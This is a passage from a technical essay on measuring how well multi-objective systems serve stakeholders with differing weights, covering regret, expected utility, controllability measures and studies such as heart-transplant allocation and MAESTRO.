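That result is less decisive than it looks, because with 130 questions the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent is only four answers. The comparison also tests the language models as much as the linear form, since a weak model could fail to use a threshold that was clearly present. And random pairs seldom include extreme outcomes, where a refusal to go below some minimum would matter most. Linear weights seem a reasonable first approximation for moderate differences between outcomes. The evaluator should ask separately whether any score is unacceptable however good the others are, and apply that answer as a minimum before calculating utility.

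### Do people's weights stay the same?

People sometimes contradict themselves for reasons that no utility function can capture. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated the same kidney-allocation comparisons on ten occasions over two weeks and found that people's answers were less stable when they considered a comparison difficult.

Keswani and colleagues ran a larger follow-up. Their participants took part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same comparison between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average. They changed their answers more often on the hardest comparisons, in which each patient was better on several features, than on the easiest.

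These figures make the heart study's 75.8 percent look better. If people give their usual answer only 80 to 94 percent of the time, even perfect knowledge of their weights could not predict their answers more often than that. Inconsistency could therefore explain much of the shortfall from 100 percent, though the comparison is rough because the two studies asked different kinds of question. The heart study asked its validation questions straight after the others, so they don't show whether the weights would last.

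Inconsistent answers are a particular problem for adaptive questionnaires, which deliberately ask about near-ties. A slip on a real near-tie does little damage, because the true weights lie just beyond the cut that the answer makes. A careless answer to an easy question can remove the true weights entirely, and later questions will then focus on the wrong region. Zilberstein and colleagues leave a small margin around each cut, which protects against slips but not carelessness. Repeating a few early questions at the end would reveal both kinds of error.

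When a stakeholder's answers change, the evaluator should ask why, because choices alone often can't show the reason. If the person has thought again, the later answers are the better guide, but if their attention wanders, an average over sessions is better. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependants should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues also found that some of their participants changed systematically, coming to rely on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random.

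### Conflict within one person

People can also change their answers because they hold two strong values and have no settled way of trading one for the other. One interviewee had to choose between a patient who had a child and would gain 10 years of life and a patient who had no dependants and would gain 20, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of 20 such interviews, each covering three comparisons, and found signs of indecision in 18 interviews, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort.

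Their model separates *indifference* from *conflict*, which a linear utility merges. It adds up the reasons for each option separately instead of subtracting one total from the other. A person is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if both are large and nearly equal.

For the stakeholder with weights (0.6, 0.4), C's lead over B on helpfulness is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B's lead on privacy is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A slightly altered version of B that scores (0.75, 0.575) gains 0.03 in weighted helpfulness over the original and loses 0.01 in weighted privacy. The linear utilities differ by 0.02 in both comparisons, but choosing between B and C involves a serious sacrifice either way, while the choice between the two versions of B hardly matters.

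If the evaluator insists on an answer, a person in either state may take a shortcut. Flanigan and Si simulated people who tossed a coin when undecided, followed their top priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The estimated weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Choices based on those weights lost only 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the utility at stake on average, but the worst single choice lost 17 to 39 percent.

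Letting people report indecision avoids the shortcuts and can also speed up learning, because someone who honestly can't decide must find the reasons on each side either weak or closely balanced. In one typical simulation, the sum of the errors in the five weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced answers, it was still 0.16 after 100, even though the simulated people used no shortcuts. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision to avoid thinking hard, a behavior the simulations did not include.

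The "too close to call" button in the heart study is the simplest form of this option and doesn't separate indifference from conflict. In the simulations, separating them made almost no difference to how fast the weights emerged, but it matters more when the evaluator interprets the result. For the stakeholder torn between B and C, the estimated utilities differ by only 0.02, but an evaluator who treats the two assistants as interchangeable would ignore either a large loss of help or a large loss of privacy.

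## Computing regret against the stakeholders' weights

Once the evaluator knows a stakeholder's weights, the table of scores shows how much that person would lose by using one system instead of the best one available. This loss is the stakeholder's *regret*. For stakeholder k, a system S and the pool P of all operating points on offer, it is

Rₖ(S) = max over y in P of uₖ(y) − max over x in S of uₖ(x),

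where uₖ is the stakeholder's linear utility. The first term is the *benchmark*, the best the stakeholder could have had from any system. The second is the best they can get from S, assuming that an adjustable system gives them the setting that suits them. A system that ignores the weights it receives can do much worse, which needs a separate test.

### Average and worst-case regret

In the invented example, nine in ten stakeholders have weights (0.7, 0.3) and can get at most 0.76, from either A's helpful setting or C. The remaining one in ten have weights (0.1, 0.9) and can get 0.92, from A's private setting.

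| System | Majority's utility | Majority's regret | Minority's utility | Minority's regret | Average regret | Worst-case regret | Hypervolume from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.112 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.76 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

*Average regret* counts each group in proportion to its size, so B's is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.112. *Worst-case regret* is the highest regret of any group, regardless of its size.

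System A has the lowest average regret and worst-case regret. C is second on average regret, and B is second on worst-case regret. Hypervolume ranks B first, A second and C third, although B has the highest average regret.

Average regret lets small losses for many people outweigh a large loss for a few. The majority's loss of 0.09 under B adds 0.081 to B's average regret, which is more than C's total average of 0.064. Worst-case regret has the opposite weakness. It ignores group size, so C would still score 0.64 if the minority were one person in a million. If an evaluator publishes each group's regret and size, readers can apply either rule.

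Adding a setting that nobody would choose also leaves regret unchanged. Suppose A gained a third setting with D's scores of (0.55, 0.55). A's hypervolume would rise from 0.36 to 0.48, above B's, but no stakeholder with linear weights would choose the new setting, so every stakeholder's regret would stay the same. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues consider hypervolume inapplicable when the evaluator knows that utility is linear.

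### Expected utility and maximum utility loss

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which trains systems through rewards on several objectives, use two closely related measures. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed them because the usual measures did not directly express what a user gains. The *expected utility metric* (EUM) is the average utility that users get when each of them takes the system's best point for their own preferences:

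EUM(S) = average over users of [ max over x in S of u(x) ].

EUM is 0.776 for A, 0.664 for B and 0.712 for C. The benchmark's average utility is also 0.776, and subtracting each system's EUM from it gives the average regrets in the table. The benchmark is the same for every system, so EUM and average regret always produce the same ranking.

*Maximum utility loss* (MUL) is the largest regret of any user in a stated set U:

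MUL(S) = max over u in U of [ max over y in P of u(y) − max over x in S of u(x) ].

If U contains only the two groups, this is the worst-case regret. If U contains every possible set of linear weights, A's MUL is 0.05, because a user with equal weights would get 0.65 from B and 0.60 from A. B's MUL is 0.4 and C's is 0.8, both for a user who cares only about privacy.

EUM depends heavily on who the users are. If every weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A scores 0.80, B 0.65 and C 0.60, so C drops from second place to last. Hayes and colleagues warn that the metric requires a good estimate of how preferences vary. They used equally likely weights when they trained a controller for a simulated dam. One round of training almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30 percent, and they conclude that hypervolume does not reflect the user's utility. The conclusion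 is right, but the two figures are weak support for it, because the first depends on where zero is set on the utility scale and the second depends on the reference point.

Reymond and colleagues call the worst-case approach highly pessimistic, because a system can reproduce nearly the whole Pareto front and still get a bad score for missing one point. They suggest measuring how far the system falls short of each point on the front, then averaging these shortfalls as if every point were equally likely to be someone's favourite. This gives 0.13 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.40 for C, which ranks B above C. Average regret ranks C above B. The rankings differ because the averaged shortfall gives the point that nine in ten people like best no more weight than B's point, which is neither group's favourite.

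One person's weights can also change over time. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mining cart to respond to changing ore prices. In this setting, researchers add up the regret relative to the best policy for the current weights, including losses while the system is still learning. A person with the majority's weights for nine days and the minority's on the tenth would accumulate a regret of 1.12 with B and 0.64 with C. These totals are ten times the average regrets in the table, but they are easier to defend because everyone has one bad day in ten, whereas in the earlier case the same tenth of the population has a bad assistant every day.

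### Choosing the benchmark

Ideally, the benchmark would be the best score vector that any system could achieve for each stakeholder, but nobody knows that vector for a language model. Hayes and colleagues suggest pooling the points of all the systems in the comparison instead, as in the table above. The regrets then depend on which systems are included.

If A drops out, the minority's best option is B, so B's regret for that group falls from 0.31 to 0, even though the group's utility from B is still 0.61. If A stays and a new System E joins with scores of (0.95, 0.95), both groups could have a utility of 0.95, so the regret of every existing system rises for both groups.

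| Systems in the pool | A: average, worst | B: average, worst | C: average, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | – | 0.081, 0.09 | 0.033, 0.33 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0.112, 0.31 | 0.064, 0.64 |
| A, B, C and E | 0.174, 0.19 | 0.286, 0.34 | 0.238, 0.67 |

E adds 0.174 to each average, so the order of A, B and C by average regret stays the same. A developer's average regret may have risen since last year only because its rivals improved. To track progress over time, the evaluator should keep the old benchmark or publish the utilities themselves.

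Adding a system to the comparison can, however, change the order by worst-case regret. System F scores (0.85, 0.55), which gives the majority 0.76 and the minority 0.58. When only F and B are compared, F's worst-case regret is 0.03 and B's is 0.09. Adding A raises the minority's benchmark to 0.92. F's worst-case regret is then 0.34 and B's is 0.31, so B ranks ahead of F.

Noise in the scores inflates the benchmark, because the option that measures best often scored well partly by luck. With ten equally good systems and as much noise as in the earlier example of ten equal settings, the average regret would appear to be about 0.031 when it is really zero. The remedy is again to choose the best option on one set of prompts and score it on another.

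Regret measured against a fixed benchmark does not depend on which rival systems are compared. The simplest benchmark is a perfect score on every objective, which is worth 1 to anyone whose weights sum to 1. But it counts any shortfall from perfection as regret, even if no system could do better. For decisions made over months or years, a *hindsight optimum* is more informative. After the period ends, an optimiser finds the best decisions that someone with perfect foresight could have made.

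### Heart transplant policies compared with hindsight

Zilberstein and colleagues used a hindsight optimum to evaluate policies for allocating donor hearts. They simulated the US system from April to December 2019 with real records of donors and patients, and scored the results with the average weights from their questionnaire. The current policy sorts patients into priority tiers by factors such as urgency, blood type and distance, then orders them by waiting time. A greedy policy gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. A third policy uses a neural network trained to imitate the choices an optimiser with perfect foresight would have made from January to March.

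| Objective | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival for a year among listed patients without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
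| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Distance travelled per heart (miles) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Regret against the hindsight optimum | 0.158 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Share of the optimum's utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

About nine tenths of the optimised policy's lead over the current policy comes from years of life. Its much smaller lead over the greedy policy comes from higher transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups. The greedy policy lowers the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients from 58.5 to 56.2 percent, but it gains so many years of life that few people would reject it for that reason. Someone whose other weights were in the average proportions would have to put about 79 percent of the total weight on that transplant rate to prefer the current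 policy to the greedy one.

No real policy could match the hindsight optimum, which is calculated using information about which hearts and patients will arrive next, so some of the optimised policy's regret of 0.025 is unavoidable. About two thirds of that regret comes from travel, where foresight cuts the average distance from 731 miles to 322. The figures don't show how much of the regret a better policy could remove. The gap of 0.011 between the optimised and greedy policies is more useful for choosing between them, since it doesn't depend on the benchmark.

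The ratios in the last row also depend on where each scale starts. If the scale for survival on the waiting list began at 80 percent instead of 50, with each percentage point worth the same as before, every policy would lose 0.168 of utility. The current policy's ratio would fall from 0.66 to 0.47 and the optimised policy's from 0.95 to 0.92. All the regrets would stay the same, so regret is the safer figure to report.

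The current policy may also look worse than it is. The simulator estimates years of life with statistical models, and the two rival policies use predictions of the same quantity to choose patients. If the predictions and the estimates share errors, the rivals' results will include gains that real patients would not have. The researchers also fitted the models to records up to 2022, which include the test period.

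Another limitation is that these regrets come from average weights. In the invented example, the average weights are (0.64, 0.36), which give C a utility of 0.712 and B 0.664. No point in the pool scores higher than C, so C has no regret on the average weights, even though one stakeholder in ten has a regret of 0.64. Averaging the weights is a valid way to find the policy with the highest average utility, but the evaluator has to calculate each person's regret to find out who loses from that policy. Zilberstein and colleagues report no individual regrets, so it is unclear how well the policy would serve the participant who disagreed with it most.

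### How errors in the weights affect regret

Weights from a questionnaire are only estimates. Let wᵢ be a stakeholder's true weight on objective i and vᵢ the estimate. The estimated advantage of option y over option x is then wrong by

Σ (vᵢ − wᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢ).

If the scores on objective i span a range of Dᵢ across the pool, this error is at most Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ| Dᵢ. Regret is the advantage of the stakeholder's best option in the pool over their best option within the system. The wrong weights may pick out different best options, but if no advantage between two options is wrong by more than this amount, the regret cannot be either. Therefore

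|estimated regret − true regret| ≤ Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ| Dᵢ.

Suppose the majority's true weights are (0.6, 0.4) rather than the estimated (0.7, 0.3). Both objectives range from 0.2 to 1.0 in the pool, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. B's estimated regret for this group is 0.09, so its true regret could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. B's exact regret under the true weights is 0.68 − 0.66 = 0.02. The bound is loose here because C and B differ by only 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.4 on privacy, much less than the full ranges. If the error were slightly larger and the true weight on helpfulness fell below about 0.57, the majority would prefer B to C.

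The same method can test the optimised transplant policy's lead over the greedy one. The differences between the two policies, measured as shares of the six scales, add up to 0.17. If every average weight were wrong by 0.03, which is about the standard error of the weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, the lead could be wrong by at most 0.03 × 0.17 ≈ 0.005. That is less than half of the measured lead of 0.011, so the optimised policy would stay ahead even with errors that large.

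An evaluator who knows only a range of possible weights can report the *maximum regret* over that range. In the earlier example, three answers to the questionnaire narrowed a stakeholder's weight on helpfulness to between 0.625 and 0.75. Over that range, B's regret is between about 0.04 and 0.125 and C's is always zero, so the evaluator could recommend C to the stakeholder without asking more questions.

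An evaluator who stops asking questions early may not know enough about the weights to compute regret if the options later change. If only B and D were available, B would have no regret under any weights, because it dominates D, so the evaluator would not need to ask any questions. If A then became available, B's regret could be anything from 0 to 0.4, depending on weights the evaluator had never asked about. Zilberstein and colleagues chose to estimate the weights rather than stop early because new transplant policies will become possible as medicine and the supply of organs change.

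### Stakeholders with a minimum requirement

Regret can be computed with any utility function that combines the objectives into one number, whether or not it is linear. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) notes that most methods in multi-objective reinforcement learning assume such a function. Suppose a stakeholder has the majority's weights, (0.7, 0.3), but refuses any assistant with a privacy score below 0.5, and that a refused assistant has a utility of 0. A's helpful setting and C are then worth 0, and the stakeholder's best option is B, at 0.67. A's private setting is acceptable but gives only 0.44. The regrets are therefore 0 for B, 0.23 for A and 0.67 for C. Without the privacy minimum, B was the only one of the three with any regret.

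The value of 0 is an assumption. It should reflect what the person would do instead, such as book the appointment by phone. If that alternative were worth 0.3, C's regret would be 0.37.

Regret can also be zero when no system meets a stakeholder's requirements. A stakeholder who insists on at least 0.7 for both objectives would reject every point that A, B and C offer. Whichever system is offered, the stakeholder's best option is to go without it, so all three have zero regret. The evaluator should report separately how many stakeholders have no acceptable option.

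Small errors matter much more when a person sets a strict minimum. B has a privacy score of 0.6, so a person who requires exactly 0.6 accepts it and has no regret. If the requirement were 0.61, only A's private setting would be acceptable, and B's regret would jump to 0.44. The bound from the previous section doesn't apply here because it assumes linear utility. Reymond and colleagues cite a more general bound for utilities that change at a limited rate. If a system comes within a margin ε of every point on the front, a user's loss is at most ε√n L, where n is the number of objectives and L is the steepest rate at which utility changes. This bound doesn't apply either, because utility jumps at a strict minimum and so no finite L exists.

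Asking people about one minimum is usually easy, but asking about combinations of minimums is harder. For their proof about general utilities, Zilberstein and colleagues imagined people who accept an outcome only if it reaches a set level on particular groups of objectives, each containing half of the objectives. There are 20 such groups with six objectives and 184,756 with 20. Any list of these groups could describe what somebody finds acceptable.

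The evaluator must also find out whether the minimum applies to the average or to every conversation. The two assistants described earlier both average 0.6 on privacy, but the first scores 0.6 every time, while the second scores 1.0 in six conversations out of ten and 0 in the others. If both always score 0.7 on helpfulness, both appear to satisfy the stakeholder who requires at least 0.5 on privacy, with a utility of 0.67. If the requirement applies to every conversation, the second assistant has a utility of 0.79 in six conversations out of ten and zero in the others, an average of 0.474. Its regret compared with the first assistant is then about 0.20, which the evaluator can find only by calculating utility for each conversation before averaging.

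## Checking that each stakeholder gets the trade-off asked for

The regret calculations so far assume that an adjustable system gives each stakeholder the setting that is best for them. A real system may misread the weights or ignore them. Suppose a programming error swaps the two numbers in System A's weight input, so that A treats a request for (0.7, 0.3) as (0.3, 0.7). The majority now gets the private setting, and the value they receive falls from 0.76 to 0.44. The minority gets the helpful setting, and the value they receive falls from 0.92 to 0.28.

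Both settings still exist, so System A dominates the same area and its hypervolume remains 0.36. The expected utility metric also stays at 0.776, because it uses the utility of each stakeholder's best setting, regardless of which setting they receive.

### Offered and delivered utility

To detect the error, the evaluator has to give the system each stakeholder's weights and score what comes back. Let S(w) be the score vector that system S produces when it receives the weights w. The *delivered regret* of stakeholder k, whose weights are wₖ, is

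Dₖ(S) = max over y in P of uₖ(y) − uₖ(S(wₖ)).

With its input reversed, A's delivered regret is 0.32 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.352, so A drops from first place to last, behind C at 0.064 and B at 0.112.

Delivered regret has two parts. The first is the regret that would remain if the system always chose its best setting for the stakeholder, and the second is the loss from choosing a different one. For the reversed A, the first part is zero, so the developer only has to fix the input. B has only one setting, so the second part is zero and only a better or more flexible system would reduce its regret. Best-choice utility is still the right measure if users can see every setting and pick one themselves.

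### Measuring controllability

*Controllability* is the degree to which changing the stated weights changes a system's behaviour in the intended direction. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, argue that the standard measures cannot show whether a system has it. Hypervolume and sparsity describe only where the operating points lie, and expected utility assumes that the system always selects the best one. They propose a separate test for each objective, based on *Spearman's rank correlation*:

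1. Run the system with many different sets of weights and record the score vectors.
2. Rank the runs by their weight on the objective, then rank them again by their score on it. Tied runs share the average of their ranks.
3. Calculate the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

For objective d, with R(Wᵈ) the ranks of the weights and R(Vᵈ) the ranks of the scores, the result is

ρᵈ = cov(R(Wᵈ), R(Vᵈ)) / (σ of R(Wᵈ) × σ of R(Vᵈ)).

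It runs from −1, when the score always falls as the weight rises, to 1, when it always rises. Four runs of System A give these ranks for helpfulness:

| Weight on helpfulness | Rank | A's score | Rank | Reversed A's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

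The correlation is 0.89 for A and −0.89 for the reversed A. A's correlation is below 1 because A gets the same score at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and the same score at 0.7 and 0.9. B gets the same score at every weight, so its correlation is undefined.

With three or more objectives, even a perfect system can score below 1, because the best available score on an objective can fall when its weight rises if the balance between the other weights also changes. An evaluator can avoid this problem by raising one weight at a time and shrinking the rest in proportion.

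Rank correlation also does not measure quality. A system with settings of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) would get the same 0.89 as A, although every stakeholder would be better off with B.

### Agents that never see the weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the standard measures on agents that play three video games. They compared an agent that received the weights as an input with an ordinary agent trained on a single combined reward, and with a version of the first agent that did not receive the weights. They trained each kind of agent 30 times per game, selected the best runs and tested them at 30 evenly spaced weightings. Only the agent that received the weights was controllable.

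| Game | Ordinary agent: hypervolume, best-choice utility | Weight-taking agent: hypervolume, best-choice utility | Rank correlations of the weight-taking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 1.33, 2.31 | 0.37, 1.69 | Avoiding death 0.52, experience 0.74, destroying towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17, 1.99 | 1.02, 1.97 | Food −0.16, eating remains −0.66, avoiding collisions 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13, 5.68 | 0.43, 5.82 | Clearing lines 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |

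In two of the three games, the ordinary agent had the higher hypervolume and the higher best-choice utility. The correlations show which objectives the weights control. With 30 weightings, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.19 in either direction, so the figures for towers and food are consistent with no control. The correlation of −0.66 is too large to be chance. Players who put more weight on eating other snakes' remains got less of it, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a flaw in the reward design.

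The ordinary agent led partly because it often played better, not only because of the measures used. A user may get more from a strong agent that ignores the weights than from a weak one that follows them. The evaluator therefore needs delivered utility to judge how well people are served, and rank correlation to judge whether they have any control over the trade-off.

### Cosine similarity and the mean inner product

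Some researchers measure control by the *cosine similarity* between the weights and the delivered scores:

cos(w, s) = (w · s) / (|w| |s|),

where w · s is the linear utility and |w| and |s| are the lengths of the two vectors. It equals 1 when the scores are in the same proportions as the weights. Averaged over the stakeholders in the invented example, it is 0.98 for A, 0.54 for the reversed A and 0.93 for B, which takes no weights at all.

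Cosine similarity cannot show the direction of an error, because a score vector that favours helpfulness too much can get the same value as one that favours privacy too much. In Snake, the ordinary agent and the weight-taking agent tied at 0.783. The measure also does not depend on how high the scores are. For the majority's weights, C's scores of (1.0, 0.2) get 0.98, while a flawless assistant's scores of (1.0, 1.0) get 0.93.

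The *mean inner product* is the delivered utility, w · S(w), averaged over the tested weightings, so it reflects the size of the scores. If each group counts in proportion to its size, it is 0.776 for A and 0.424 for the reversed A, and the difference, 0.352, is the average delivered regret. But a high value doesn't prove control, since B gets 0.664 without using the weights.

Percentage gains in this measure depend on where the scales start, as do the ratios for the transplant policies. The 30.2 percent gain that Xie and colleagues report on a safety task is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

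### Reporting the worst-served weighting

An average can also conceal a weighting that the system serves badly. Lee and colleagues therefore add two measures to hypervolume and the mean inner product. The *minimum scalarised return* is the lowest delivered utility at any tested weighting. The *preference gap* is the highest delivered utility minus the lowest. With weights on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the invented systems score as follows:

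| System | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Mean inner product | Minimum scalarised return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A with reversed input | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Lee and colleagues warn that a small preference gap can mean either that a model serves all weightings evenly or that it ignores them. B has the smallest gap here, 0.1 (the difference between its two scores, 0.7 and 0.6), because it behaves the same way for everyone. Reversing A's input leaves its gap at 0.40, and the fault shows up only in the mean inner product and the minimum.

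Some weightings give every system a low utility, so a system's lowest utility doesn't measure its regret. A's lowest utility is 0.60, at equal weights, where the best available option gives only 0.65.

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, chooses the weightings on which a language model trains. At first, every weighting is equally likely. In each round, the model answers prompts under a sample of weightings, and the algorithm makes those with low weighted rewards more likely to appear in training. Training on a fixed mix of weightings can raise the average reward while lowering performance at rare weightings. For example, a change that gains 0.1 at nine weightings in ten and loses 0.1 at the tenth raises the average by 0.08. A good mix is also hard to pick in advance. Of three fixed mixes that Lee and colleagues tried, the one concentrated on balanced weights was best for harmlessness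 against helpfulness and worst for humour against helpfulness.

The experiment compared MAESTRO with several methods built on the same model, Llama-2-7B. Rewarded Soups blends specialists trained on one objective each, and Bone Soups blends specialists trained on mixtures of objectives. Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt, and Panacea feeds the objective weights into the network's internal parameters. The results below are for harmlessness and helpfulness at 11 weightings, averaged over five training seeds. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

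| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 2.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

MAESTRO's minimum is 0.35 higher than Bone Soups'. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard deviation between seeds is only about 0.03 for MAESTRO and 0.02 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO's lead on harmlessness and helpfulness also held when Lee and colleagues re-scored the answers with other reward models. Panacea's gap is nearly as small as MAESTRO's, but its minimum is less than half as high.

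MAESTRO serves the weightings evenly, but the last column shows that its return at the weighting it serves best is 1.92, lower than for Bone Soups, Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context. Its gap is therefore small partly because its best return is lower, and looking at the gap alone would make this seem like an improvement.

The results for summaries, scored on quality and faithfulness, are less favourable to MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues say that it has the highest hypervolume on this task too, but it leads Bone Soups by only 1.478 to 1.470, and its standard deviation between seeds is 0.111. Panacea has the highest mean inner product, 0.67, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would choose it. But it also has the largest gap, 3.14, and the lowest minimum, −0.62, which means that its worst-served weighting does worse than any weighting under the other methods.

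A system may also respond weakly to the weights because there is little to trade off. The two reward models for summaries put pairs of answers in the same order 44 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figure was 26 percent. When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary-quality model with another, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every weighting, but models trained separately for each weighting also differed only slightly. This comparison helps show whether a system is failing to follow the weights users request or simply has little to trade off.

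### Single answers from an allocation system

Someone who gives a system one set of weights gets one answer, and the rest of the front is of no use to them. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether answers follow the weights, using 19 problems in which a simulated city divides resources among competing demands. Alongside hypervolume, they report the share of answers that no other answer from the same system dominates. They also compute an *ordering score* by raising the weight on one objective in steps, filling in the other weights at random, and calculating Spearman's correlation between that weight and the score on that objective. They rescale the correlation so that 1 means perfect control and 0.5 means no association.

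| Problem | Method | Hypervolume | Undominated answers | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | Pareto Set Learning | 99% of the ideal | 22% | 0.98 |
| 5c | Pareto Set Learning | 92% of the ideal | 27% | 0.65 |
| 5c | PPO with weights as input | 90% of the ideal | 86% | 0.92 |
| 6c | PPO with a plain network | 7.9 million | 13% | 0.82 |
| 6c | PPO with a graph network | 33.7 million | 15% | 0.54 |

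On Problem 4a, Pareto Set Learning has almost the ideal hypervolume and follows the weights closely. Yet for 78 percent of the weightings tested, its answer was dominated by one it gave for another weighting, meaning that the other answer was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Hypervolume doesn't reflect this because dominated points add nothing to it, even when they are the answers users receive.

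On Problem 5c, the two methods are effectively tied on hypervolume but differ greatly on the other measures. The hypervolume gap is well within the variation between the five seeds. On Problem 6c, the graph network has more than four times the plain network's hypervolume, but its ordering score of 0.54 means the weights have almost no consistent effect. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a system with a lower hypervolume may reflect users' preferences better.

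Evaluators should report the ordering score alongside the share of undominated answers, because a system that gives everyone the same answer has no dominated answers and so gets a perfect share.

### When training removes the choices

A system can also fail its stakeholders because training leaves it with too few good settings. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trace one such failure to a shortcut for reusing training data. After each attempt, the training program replaces the weights the agent was given with weights that match the trade-off it achieved. Suppose a hopping robot has to balance speed against energy use but falls over almost at once. The program then labels the robot's brief shuffle as exactly what the user wanted. After many such falls, the agent learns to serve only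 a narrow range of weights.

Bonin and colleagues tested the shortcut with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. It harmed performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task and improved it in one. They judged harm mainly by the expected utility metric, which they define as the average return delivered at each weighting. Zintgraf and colleagues use the same name for the average return from the best choice at each weighting, so an evaluator comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses.

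They measure the narrowing by the *abandoned preference mass*, the share of weightings at which utility falls below 90 percent of what the same algorithm achieves without the shortcut. If System A lost its private setting and became System C, its utility would fall below that threshold at every weight on helpfulness below about 0.46. In the 19 harmed combinations, the average share was 69 percent. Mixing three parts of the requested weights with one part of the achieved weights cut the average to 6 percent and restored normal performance in 16 of the 19.

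The number of distinct trade-offs that remained was a poorer measure of the harm. On one hopping task, the agent still offered varied trade-offs, but utility had fallen below the 90 percent threshold at every weighting. These experiments cover only simulated control tasks with two or three objectives, so it is unclear how often the same collapse occurs in language models.

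## Finding a failure on a minority objective that the totals hide

A developer can remove a setting that some users depend on and still report better overall results. Suppose System A's developer replaces it with System G, which behaves the same for everyone and scores (1.0, 0.4). G is as helpful as A's helpful setting and 0.2 more private, but the private setting is gone. Privacy is a *minority objective* here, because only one stakeholder in ten gives it a large weight. If A follows the weights it receives, and the benchmark for regret is the better of A and G, the groups fare as follows:

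| Group | System | Helpfulness received | Privacy received | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Majority (90%) | G | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Minority (10%) | A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Minority (10%) | G | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Everyone, on average | A | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.776 | 0.054 |
| Everyone, on average | G | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.046 |

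Every average improves, and even average privacy rises because nine people in ten gain a little while one in ten loses a lot. Hypervolume measured from (0, 0) rises from 0.36 to 0.40, and neither system dominates the other. But the minority's utility halves, which worst-case regret reflects by rising from 0.06 to 0.46.

### Why the usual measures miss the loss

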